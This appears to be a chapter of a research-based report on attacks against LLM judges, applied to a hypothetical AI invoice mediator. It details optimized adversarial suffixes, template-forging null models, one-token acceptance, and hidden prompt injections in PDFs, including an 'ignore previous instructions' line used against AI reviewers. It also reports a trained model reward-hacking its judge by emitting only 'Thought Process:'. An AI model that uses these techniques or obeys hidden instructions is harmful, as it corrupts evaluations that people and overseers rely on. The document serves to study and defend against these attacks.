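Ranking every group for every candidate phrase takes too much computing, so the search looks for the phrase that raises the average score instead. It is a greedy search, which means that it takes the best available step each time and never goes back:

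1. Start with an empty phrase.
2. Try every word in a large English word list as the next word. For each one, add the extended phrase to all the training texts and have the judge score them.
3. Keep the word that gives the highest average score.
4. Repeat until the phrase has four words.

Against a pairwise judge, step 2 uses the probability that the attacked text wins, computed once with that text shown first and once with it shown second.

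With a list of 20,000 words and 40 training texts, four rounds would take 3.2 million scorings, while trying every four-word phrase would mean testing 1.6 × 10¹⁷ phrases. However, this shortcut misses words that work only in combination. Raina and colleagues avoided sending so many queries to someone else's system by searching on a proxy judge, FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters and is small enough for an attacker to run.

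They used two collections of machine-written text that people had already rated. SummEval has 100 news passages with 16 summaries each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The researchers ran the search on only a fifth of the passages and conversations, using two texts from each, for a total of 40 summaries and 24 replies. They then tested the phrases on the other passages and conversations. They ran a separate search for each collection, format and quality being judged. The table shows how FlanT5-xl itself responded to the four-word phrases.

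| What the judge rated | Pointwise score, 1 to 5 | Average chance of winning a pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency with the article | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50% → 57.1% |
| Chat replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50% → 53.9% |
| Chat replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50% → 54.1% |

Adding two words improved the average pointwise rank for overall summary quality from 8.5 to 1.18. Adding four improved it to 1.03, so nearly every summary, however poor, ranked above the 15 unaltered summaries it was compared with. A search run on Llama 2 7B, a larger model, worked at least as well. Some phrases found on FlanT5-xl also raised the scores that other models gave.

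The phrases that fooled the pointwise judge consist mostly of obscure words of praise strung together without grammar, and they do not describe the text they follow. A person reading a contractor's statement would notice one at once, and software that flags improbable wording catches many of them.

### Why pairwise comparison held up better

The attack had little effect on the pairwise judge. The phrase found for overall summary quality improved the average rank only from 8.5 to 7.96, and adding words didn't reliably help. The win probability on the test summaries was 52.8% with one word, 46.5% with two, 54.5% with three and 51.3% with four. The search adds a word in every round even if none helps, and it chooses each word based on only a few texts, so it can easily pick one that fails on others.

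Raina and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. A pointwise judge scores the attacked text alone, so the attacker only has to find an odd input that the model associates with a high score. A pairwise judge compares the attacked text with a rival, so the phrase has to work whatever the rival text contains.

They also tested a more specific explanation, that the attack is hard because the judge names the winner by its position. The phrase has to make the judge print "A" when the attacked text comes first and "B" when it comes second, so a string that only makes "A" more likely helps in one order and hurts in the other. If this were the main obstacle, fixing the position should make the attack much easier, but it did not. The best phrase improved the average rank from 8.5 to 6.2 when the attacked text always came first, and to 7.1 when it always came second. Both results are close to what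 the attack achieved when the judge read both orders.

Pointwise judging, which scores each text alone, was easier to fool than pairwise judging partly because it was less accurate on summaries. FlanT5-xl's overall pointwise scores for summaries had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings, against 0.55 for its pairwise verdicts. Its average pointwise scores for the 16 summarizing systems all lay between 3.61 and 3.79, so a gain of half a point would lift almost any summary above its rivals. But on chat replies the two formats agreed with people about equally well (0.36 and 0.39 overall), and the pairwise judge was still much harder to fool. Something about comparing texts seems to help, though the experiments don't identify what.

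Wording can sway pairwise judges, since Hwang and colleagues swayed one with a single persuasive line. Reading the homeowner's statement might give the invoice mediator some of the protection that pairwise judges have, but a phrase that pushes numbers upward might still work on it.

### Beating rivals the attacker hasn't seen

A stronger search did succeed against pairwise judges. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces JudgeDeceiver, a method that generates a string of about 20 tokens for one chosen question. The attacker adds the string to a weak answer so that the judge will pick that answer over any others.

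The attacker has white-box access to the judge and knows the prompt template, which benchmarks often publish. It doesn't know the rival answers or where its own answer will appear. JudgeDeceiver simulates the rival answers by having GPT-4 rephrase a request for an answer in many ways and another public model (GPT-3.5 in the experiments) respond to each version. To account for the unknown position, the search places the attacker's answer in every position and adds up the results.

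The search then tries to minimize a loss, a number that falls as the string gets better at its job. The loss has three terms:

total loss = α × L₁ + β × L₂ + λ × L₃

- L₁, the target-aligned generation loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge writes one particular sentence, which declares the attacker's answer the winner.
- L₂, the target-enhancement loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of a single token in that sentence, the letter or number that identifies the attacker's answer.
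- L₃, the adversarial perplexity loss, measures how improbable the string itself looks to the model. It keeps the search away from gibberish that a filter could catch.

The constants α, β and λ set the weight of each term.

Suppose the winning sentence has six tokens. The judge gives the identifying letter a probability of 10%, and each of the other five a probability of 90% given the tokens before it. L₁ is then 2.83, of which the letter contributes 2.30. If a change to the string raises the letter's probability to 50%, L₁ falls by 1.61. L₂ falls by about the same amount, so the search counts the gain on the deciding token twice, while making the rest of the sentence more likely counts for little.

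L₃ is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the string's tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, L₃ is 50. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) gives this term without the exponential. Both versions rank strings in the same order, but the exponential penalizes very improbable strings far more heavily.

Minimizing the loss is awkward because the attacker can't change a token slightly, as it could change a number. It has to replace the whole token. JudgeDeceiver uses the judge's gradients, the rates at which the loss would change with small changes to the input, to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. One step works like this:

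1. For each position in the string, list the replacement tokens that the gradients predict will reduce the loss most.
2. Pick a random batch of these replacements and calculate the true loss for each, because the prediction is only approximate.
3. Make the replacement with the lowest loss.

The search begins with one set of simulated rivals. Once the string wins in every position against that set, the search adds another set and continues against both, for up to 600 steps in total.

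Shi and colleagues tested JudgeDeceiver on only 20 questions because each search took so long. Ten came from MT-Bench and ten from LLMBar, a benchmark of how well judges recognize answers that follow instructions. The judges, Mistral-7B and Openchat-3.5, are both small open models. They compared each attacker's answer with 50 answers from ten other models. The attack success rate was the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the attacker's answer, averaged over both orders of presenting the two answers. A stricter measure counted only the pairs in which the judge chose the attacker's answer in both orders.

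In the paper's first version, from March 2024, the success rate was 88% to 93%, depending on the judge and the benchmark, and 79% to 87% on the stricter measure. A handwritten sentence praising the answer succeeded in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, and much of that success came from position bias. With Mistral-7B as the judge on LLMBar, it succeeded 18.8% of the time, but the judge chose the attacker's answer in both orders only 0.2% of the time. An older gradient search without the judge-specific losses succeeded in about 30% to 40% of cases. Promptfoo's *LLM Judge Prompt Injection* describes a 2025 attack that used the same older search on two 3-billion-parameter judges and succeeded in just over 30% of cases. The design of the loss therefore seems to matter more than access to gradients.

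In further tests on a single question, the success rate was 97% with all three terms, 87% without L₁, and 84% without L₂. It was 98% without L₃, the term that makes the string look more natural, so including that term barely reduced success. The number of simulated rivals had a larger effect. A string optimized in groups of four answers won at least 98% of the time in groups of two to four, but only 79% of the time in groups of five. Optimizing in groups of five raised that rate to at least 99%.

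A mediation is an easier case because it has only one rival text. The contractor doesn't have the homeowner's statement, but could ask a chatbot to write a dozen plausible versions and test drafts against them. This also helps with honest tuning, because a draft that does well against all of them is less likely to depend on a lucky guess about what the homeowner will say.

JudgeDeceiver's success is consistent with the earlier result for pairwise comparison, because its string can use any 20 tokens and has to work for only one question, while the greedy phrase has to work on any article and any summary with four dictionary words. Raina and colleagues also tried a gradient search, starting from their finished phrases. It changed the pairwise results very little and weakened the pointwise attack, moving the average rank for overall summary quality from 1.03 to 2.42.

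A disputant needs to win only one case, so JudgeDeceiver's narrower aim would be enough. The obstacle is that few parties will have the weights of the mediator's model. The final version of the paper, which Shi and colleagues presented at a computer security conference in 2024, extends the attack to AI search, tool selection and AI-generated training feedback.

### Do the attacks work on newer judges?

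Every judge in these 2024 experiments is now out of date, and most were small even then. Newer tests show that search still works on many judges, though its success rate varies widely.

One comes from *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which Li, Wu and Liu (2025) attacked judges that answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution to a problem is correct. The judge's decision depends on the gap between its raw scores for the two words:

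F = z(No) − z(Yes)

The judge answers "Yes" when F is negative. Gradient searches often produce strings too improbable for ordinary writers to use, with perplexities in the millions. Li and colleagues looked for likely strings instead. They had the judge's own model start writing a solution, kept its most probable openings of up to seven tokens, and checked which turned F negative. The resulting strings have perplexities between 1 and 100.

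In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, the pool held at least one such string that, when it replaced the whole answer, turned "No" into "Yes" on more than 90% of the wrong answers the judge had rejected. But each pool could hold hundreds of strings, and the typical string flipped about 30%. Qwen3-30B answered "Yes" 50% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, when one everyday word of agreement replaced the answer.

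The strings worked much less well when added to a real statement, as a disputant would use them. Added to a wrong solution, they flipped an average of 58.1% of verdicts from Omni-Judge, a model that specializes in grading mathematics, and 27.5% from Llama 3.2 3B. The rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and zero for two other specialized judges. Retraining judges on the strings also cut the success rate sharply.

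Larger models don't always resist these attacks better. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive search succeeded 73.8% of the time against a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 72.3% against one with 27 billion. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 25% to 46% of the time. Those two were leading models in 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the judges a platform would choose today.

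The most recent test targets Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. A developer gives Jev a question with fixed answer options, such as "Is this article about sports?", and in about 0.3 seconds it returns a probability for each option rather than text. Developers use it to sort and route content and to judge AI output. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first added ordinary injected commands to the material being judged. These never changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. The researchers then tried a search that needs only Jev's probabilities.

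The goal was to turn a correct and confident "yes" into "no" with a suffix of at most 32 tokens. The suffix couldn't contain any word that named the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. The search imitates evolution:

1. Keep the 16 best suffixes found so far.
2. Make 64 new ones by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing words, or by combining two suffixes. Most of the words come from a list of about 110.
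3. Send each new suffix to Jev with the document and record the probability of "no."
4. Keep the best 16, with a small penalty for length, and repeat.

Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical queries, so the search tests each apparent success three more times and accepts it only if at least two of those tests also flip the answer. Simple word edits take almost no time to generate, whereas having another language model write the candidates would take up most of the search's running time. On a short email, 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost around $0.10.

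On nine public collections of documents, these searches flipped the answer for 58 of 180 documents (32%). Half of the successful searches needed more than 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the searches reached their query limit, so an attacker who made more queries would succeed more often.

To find a universal suffix, the researchers scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training documents, then tested the best one on new documents. One suffix per collection flipped the verdict on 114 of these 264 documents (43%), while an irrelevant, neutral note flipped none. The rate ranged from 10% for news stories to 67% for patents. It was 57% for European Court of Human Rights decisions, even though the suffix made up only about 0.5% of the text.

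The universal suffixes did better overall than suffixes made for a single document, probably because the universal search had a larger query budget. It could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, or 50,000 queries in all, compared with 2,000 for a single-document search. At the price and speed of the email searches, 50,000 queries would cost about $2.50 and take roughly an hour, and the suffix could then be reused for free.

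Most of the suffixes raise the question of whether the negative answer is accurate, and none gives Jev an order. They depend on exact wording, and versions with parts removed or rearranged flipped at most 4% of the documents. An extra instruction to treat the document as untrusted content didn't weaken the five suffixes that kept the full form of the question.

A suffix can also work on questions other than the one used to find it. One suffix, found using full-length scientific papers and a question about computer science, flipped Jev's answers for 90% to 100% of the documents in five other collections, where the questions were different, such as whether a news story was about sports. That suffix was exceptional, because the average across all 72 pairings of a suffix with another collection was 18%. Still, it means that a party could search for a suffix on a public service and use it on a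 private one that runs the same model with a different template.

Jev's tasks are simpler than mediation, and its operator could make this search harder by hiding the probabilities. But a platform might well use a fast model for preliminary findings, such as whether the homeowner agreed to a later finishing date. If the correct answer is "yes," the homeowner would have a reason to look for such a suffix.

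### Searching by comparison alone

Many services return only text, so a search that relies on small changes in probability can't work on them directly. Asking the model to rate its own confidence doesn't solve the problem. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tried this with images, asking a Qwen model how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that a picture showed a dog. As the picture changed step by step, the model's true probabilities shifted gradually, but its stated confidence was almost always 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to guide a search that depends on small changes.

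They got a usable signal by showing the model two versions and asking which was closer to the goal. That is enough for hill climbing, a search that keeps any change that seems to be an improvement:

1. Start with a text or image and make a small random change.
2. Show the model both versions and ask which is closer to the goal.
3. If it chooses the new version, continue from there. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
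4. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

The model doesn't have to be right every time for the attack to work. Zhang and colleagues checked its choices against its hidden scores and found that it wrongly chose the new version only when the two versions were nearly equal, so those mistakes did little harm to the attack. More often it rejected a real improvement, which only wastes a query. Attacks took an average of 5 to 450 queries, depending on the task.

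In the image tests, the search tried to stop a model from recognizing an object by making changes too small for a person to see. It succeeded on 5% of 57 pictures with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, 21% with one of 7 billion and 47% with one of 72 billion. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable models are easier to attack because they are better at comparing. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since the rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 14% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 26% for Claude Opus 4 and 35% for GPT-5 mini.

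Zhang and colleagues didn't try the method on language-model judges, though a pairwise judge already makes the kind of comparison the method needs. Text may also be harder to attack than images, because a search can adjust millions of pixels slightly without anyone noticing, while a single changed word is visible and can alter the meaning. For text, the researchers replaced random runs of tokens in a suffix, which produces strings that no disputant could explain.

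The contractor could use the same loop with sensible edits, such as a different opening or a shorter account of the delay, and reject any edit that changed the facts. As with choosing among drafts, having the chatbot compare versions directly avoids the ties caused by its round figures. But the chatbot's choices may not match the figures it would propose, so the contractor would still need to compare the chatbot's average proposals for the first and final drafts.

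## How did answers that say nothing top automatic leaderboards?

The phrases in the last section mostly worked as additions to a real answer. In 2024, researchers tested whether a judge would still give high marks if there was no real answer at all. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, ran null models, programs that return the same fixed text whatever the question, through three automatic benchmarks. (This is Xiaosen Zheng, not the Lianmin Zheng who led MT-Bench.)

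AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 model. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 questions, and the judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4-1106-Preview, OpenAI's leading model in late 2023, judged answers on all three. The table compares the null models with the best genuine entries as of October 1, 2024. AlpacaEval lists community-submitted results separately from those its maintainers verified.

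| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified entry | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Best community entry | 78.5% | 77.6% | | |
| Null model, handwritten text | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, text plus random search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

The null model's clearest win was on MT-Bench. Its 0.4-point lead on Arena-Hard-Auto was well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, it led by eight points on the length-controlled score but was slightly behind the best community entry on the raw score.

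Length control is meant to keep long answers from inflating scores on the leaderboard, but it added almost ten points to the win rate of the null model, which answered nothing. The null model's text was short, which made the length term in the correction formula negative, so removing that term raised the win rate.

### Self-praise and imitation

Zheng and colleagues first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts, some with claims of meeting every criterion and others with praise for their own clarity and structure. With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, the texts they reported won less than 1% of the time, and a text that was just an order to name it the winner won 0.0% of the time. The judge's prompt also contained the question and a competent rival answer, and praise didn't make up for the missing answer. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, similar lines raised scores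 by a few percent, but they accompanied a worked solution.

The null model succeeded with a text that imitated the evaluation template, which uses headings and punctuation to mark where each answer begins and ends. The text included a fake end to the model's own answer, followed by a fake question that asked for no output and two fake blank answers. The judge apparently mistook these for the real question and answers.

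The text was built to win in either position, so averaging over both orders was no defense. When it came second, the judge seemed to be comparing two blank answers, and position bias led it to choose the one listed first, which carried the null model's label. When the text came first, the rival's real answer came after the forged question and seemed not to follow it.

Zheng and colleagues wrote a separate text for each benchmark's template. Under Arena-Hard-Auto's template, the judge must write its own answer before comparing the others, but the handwritten text still won 67.2% of the time.

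### What random search added

The researchers then put a short string in front of the handwritten text and improved it by random search, which is simpler than the word-by-word search described earlier:

1. Pick one token in the string at random and replace it with another random token.
2. Run the judge on a handful of training questions, and add up the negative logarithms of the probability that it picks the null model.
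3. Keep the change if the total hasn't risen. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the null model has a 40% chance of winning on one training question and an 80% chance on another. The negative natural logs of these chances add up to 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.14. If a change moves the chances to 60% and 75%, the total falls to 0.80, so the search keeps the change even though the chance of winning on the second question fell slightly.

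The training questions came from a different public collection, so the string had to work on benchmark questions the search had never used. The search for AlpacaEval used ten questions and 384 steps, or 3,840 judgments if each question counts once per step. The search for MT-Bench used 256 steps. On AlpacaEval, the adjusted win rate rose from 76.8% to 86.5%, which understates the effect because the raw win rate rose by 17.4 points.

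With Llama 3 models as judges, nearly all of the win rate came from the search. The handwritten text alone had a length-controlled win rate of 2.9% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter model. After up to 8,192 search steps, the rates were 95.4% and 95.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 follows instructions less well than GPT-4, which made the forged question less effective. With GPT-4 as the judge, by contrast, an optimized string without the imitation was ineffective.

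The attack works at least as well when added to a real statement, which a disputant would have. When the researchers appended their text to answers from GPT-3.5, the win rate started higher than the null model's and also rose above 90%.

The judge that this attack fooled, GPT-4-1106-Preview, remains in use. It is the default judge for AlpacaEval in the benchmarking toolkit EvalScope, according to the toolkit's documentation page *alpaca eval*. EvalScope reports only the raw win rate, so the null model would at least get no bonus for brevity.

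### Punctuation that passes for a correct answer

Some judges accept a single colon as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem while using reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems. A judge, Qwen2.5 72B, rewarded each response it judged to match a reference answer. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases. In a later test, about 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all its responses correct.

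The researchers then tried ten trivial responses on 12 judges: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon and six opening phrases, such as "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from two collections of general questions and three of mathematics problems. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the response, and assessed whether the response matched the reference. The table gives the share of trivial responses each judge accepted, first averaged over all responses and collections, then for the combination of response and collection it accepted most often.

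| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialized) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialized) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialized) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
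| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The standard prompt told judges to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so accepting a trivial response also violated the operator's instructions. Acceptance rates depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of trivial responses in one of the general collections and 28.2% on problems from a high-school mathematics competition.

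Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero, but on one of the general collections it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation covers mathematics better than other subjects.

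Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five votes lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

More training was the repair that worked. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong answers. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary graded examples. After this training, the smaller model accepted almost none of the ten test responses, although none of them was in the training data. Its agreement with human graders rose from 0.80 to 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

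Most of that improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM started from the same Qwen2.5 7B model and trained on those examples alone, which cut its average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the new fragments mainly removed the remaining bad cases, including the 11.5% worst case.

### Do judges in 2026 still fall for this?

Researchers don't seem to have rerun the null-model experiment on 2026 judges, but a similar failure has turned up by accident. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to grade a small model's mathematical proofs from 0 to 7. Some of the write-ups contained no mathematics, just the problem prompt repeated, sometimes for more than 100,000 characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave these 0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did too, though it gave one of them 4. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, an open model with 30 billion parameters,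 gave them 7 on all five tries.

Nemotron's reasons described a complete geometric proof. Its rubric was based on reference solutions, so it may have credited the write-up with steps that appeared only in the rubric. The repeated prompts also contained stray conversation turns, which could have made it unclear where the submission ended, as in the null-model attack. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

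Averaging scores didn't solve the problem. The same judge repeated its mistake across five tries, and averaging three judges' scores of 7, 0 and 0 still gives 2.3, more than twice what a typical attempt earned. The researchers had checked their judges against 90 human-graded proofs, none of which was empty. To fix the problem, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro's score alone whenever Nemotron's was the highest and the three judges' scores were at least four points apart.

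Ordinary wrong answers also still get through. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that four judges, at their default settings, accepted 18% to 55% of wrong answers to factual questions. These answers had some content, so the result is stronger evidence of weak grading than of vulnerability to trivial tokens. A closer parallel is Qwen3-30B, which in late 2025 often accepted a single word of agreement in place of an answer. This thin evidence suggests that the strongest current judges reject most empty answers, while some open models still don't.

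### The judge or the template?

GPT-4 failed in the null-model experiment mostly because of the template. It gave a win rate of less than 1% to an answer that praised itself, but 76.8% to one that forged the template's structure. AlpacaEval's template is public and marks its boundaries with ordinary punctuation, which any entrant can type. An operator could make forgery harder by marking each submission with a random code that changes from case to case, and by removing anything in a submission that looks like a boundary.

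Hiding the template's wording may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the template, ran their search on the rewritten versions, and tested the result on the original, where it had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%. But the judge was Llama 3 8B, which the search had fooled and the imitation had not, so the test doesn't show whether a hidden template would have protected GPT-4.

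Sometimes the fault is in the surrounding software. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an AI agent that was supposed to summarize a chapter but stopped without writing anything. The scoring program marked the submission invalid but still gave it a perfect score. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that many take the result from files or output that the agent controls.

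Better boundaries wouldn't stop a judge from accepting a colon as an answer, because it is already clear where the colon begins and ends. The weakness is in the model, but it mostly showed up when a judge had a reference answer and had to say yes or no. An invoice mediator has no reference answer and proposes a sum, but it could have a related problem if the platform uses a checklist with yes-or-no items, such as whether the contractor documented the state of the floor. A weak model might then credit the contractor with evidence that appears only in the checklist.

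A mediation service is more likely to share the template problem, because it also has to paste text from opposing parties into one prompt. In the example template at the start, the label for the homeowner's statement comes directly after the contractor's text. The contractor could forge that label and add a concession the homeowner never made. This would be fabricating evidence, which goes far beyond changing the presentation, and anyone who read the statement would notice the forgery. The risk therefore depends on who reads the submissions. In the AAA's process, the homeowner could object when checking the summaries. With Adri's private chats, the homeowner might see only the proposed figure.

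## Do instructions hidden in a document change the verdict?

If the homeowner reads the contractor's statement, a forged label or an order addressed to the AI will stand out. The contractor could avoid this by putting the text where only software will find it. For example, the contractor could attach the signed quote as a PDF with a line in white type telling any AI that reads the file to propose the full $10,000. The homeowner would see an ordinary quote on screen and on paper.

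A line like that is a prompt injection, text inside a submission that the model treats as an instruction rather than as material to judge. It takes a minute to write and, unlike the machine-optimized strings described earlier, needs no search. But it works only if the text reaches the model and the model obeys it.

### How hidden text reaches a model

A PDF or Word file stores its characters separately from their font, size, color and position. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for Brazilian lawyers, explains that most AI systems extract the characters and ignore most of the formatting, so white type on a white background reaches the model as ordinary text. Anyone can check roughly what a model would receive by selecting everything in the file and pasting it into a plain text editor.

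White type is the simplest way to hide a command. People can also shrink the type to one point, push it off the edge of the page, cover it with an image, use characters that have no visible width, or put the command in the file's properties. The state courts of Minas Gerais in Brazil gave their judges a longer list in CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It includes commands spelled out by the first letters of successive paragraphs.

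An altered font is harder to spot. Every font has a table that maps each stored character to the shape drawn on the page. Someone can edit the table so that a stored "I" appears as a "C", a stored "g" as an "o", and so on. The page then shows a copyright notice while the file contains a command. Software that works from an image of the page would read only the notice, but according to Sagin, modern systems almost never work from an image when the file already contains text.

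A plain text box gives the contractor fewer ways to hide instructions because it discards font color and size, though invisible characters might survive. Supporting documents such as contracts and invoices are a likelier route, since they usually arrive as files.

### Tests on research papers

In 2025, journalists discovered that researchers were hiding instructions in preprints on arXiv, a public repository of scientific papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes reports in *Nature* and the *Guardian* of white text and instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive or to leave out anything negative. The ICLR conference has since classed such instructions as research misconduct. The reports showed that authors had tried the trick, but not whether it had changed any reviews. Researchers test its effect by having a model review the same paper with and without the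 hidden text.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested hidden instructions on 13 models in *When Reject Turns into Accept*. They put each attack in white one-point type in the corner of the last page, then converted the PDF to text with the kind of software that automated reviewing tools use. The models scored papers from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, and a total of 21 or more out of 35 was in the acceptance range. Eight open models reviewed 200 documents, of which 170 were real conference submissions and 30 were conference templates with no research in them. Five commercial models reviewed 50 documents, including 15 templates.

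The researchers wrote 15 kinds of hidden text. Some disguised a command with misspellings or symbols, some presented a perfect score as a test of the software, and some falsely claimed that experts had endorsed the paper. The table shows how much the most effective kind and the median kind raised each model's acceptance rate.

| Reviewer model | Most effective attack (percentage points) | Median attack (percentage points) |
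|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 22B | +86 | +25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +82 | +51 |
| Falcon 3 10B | +67 | +33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +48 | +31 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +47 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +39 | +14 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +38 | 0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +35 | +35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper calls these percentage increases, but they match simple shares of papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13%, for example, is what six papers out of 46 would give.)

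The median is the better guide for an author who can't test the attacks on the reviewer's model first. The gap between open and commercial models is wide by either measure, but a sample of 50 papers could easily miss a flip rate of one or two percent.

Some of the results for open models depend more on the model than on the attack. Tulu 3's acceptance rate rose by exactly the same amount with 11 of the 15 texts, so it probably wasn't responding to their content. Qwen 3's average score rose by at most about 2 points out of 35, yet its acceptance rate rose by 38 percentage points with one attack, probably because many papers had scored just below the cutoff.

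False endorsements often backfired, as they had with the wrong mathematical solutions. A hidden claim that a workshop had unanimously praised the paper lowered GPT-5's average score by about one point and Falcon 3's by four.

### A plain command and newer models

Li, Xiong and colleagues used a much simpler attack on a larger sample. They used an altered font to hide one instruction at the top of each of 898 papers from three conferences, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and write only a positive review. Twelve models reviewed each paper with and without the instruction, scoring it from 1 to 10. Among papers that a model had first scored below 8, the researchers counted how many rose to 8 or more, a clear recommendation to accept. The ranges in the table cover the three conferences.

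| Reviewer model | Papers first scored below 8 | Share of those raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99–100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–100% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79–91% | 7–8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38–61% | 12–58% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9–48% | 27–46% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6–29% | 25–68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28–70% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13–44% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14–48% | 63–71% |
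| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–47% | 65–71% |

The table leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which scored so few papers below 8 that its percentages mean little.

The company that made the model mattered more than its size or age. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, never raised a paper's score to 8. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest of the 12 models, followed hidden instructions about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was almost a year older. OpenAI's models did become more resistant over time, from GPT-4o mini in 2024 to the GPT-5 models.

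Part of the difference comes from how generously the models scored papers to begin with. GPT-5.4 scores harshly, so most papers needed a large increase to reach 8, while a Gemini model's low-scoring papers may have been only one step away. But the gap is nearly the same when any increase counts. GPT-5.4 raised the scores of 7% to 13% of its low-scoring papers, and some of those increases were probably run-to-run variation. The three Gemini models raised the scores of 73% to 79% of theirs.

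Gemini 2.5 Flash's generous scoring also helps explain why it looks so vulnerable here but so resistant in the test by Sahoo and colleagues, where its acceptance rate never rose by more than four points. At one of the conferences, it had already given 86% of the papers an 8 or more, so the hidden line could raise only the other 14% to that level. It raised 65% of those, or about 9% of all the papers. At another conference, the same calculation gives 32%, so something else must differ too. The two teams used different wording, scoring systems and positions in the file, any of which could matter.

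Li, Xiong and colleagues varied the position, repetition and wording of the hidden instruction for Gemini 3 Flash. At the end of the paper, the instruction raised 87% of the low-scoring papers to 8 or more, compared with 69% at the top in the main experiment. Repeating it up to nine times didn't reliably help. Wording had the largest effect, and the strongest wording controlled nearly every score. An author who tested a few wordings would therefore do better against a weak model than the table suggests. Neither team tested a larger Claude model or any model released since the summer of 2026.

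### Hidden instructions at two conferences

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which hid instructions in the papers submitted to it. Reviewers could choose between a rule that banned language models and one that allowed limited use. To catch people who broke the ban, the organizers added text to every PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review.

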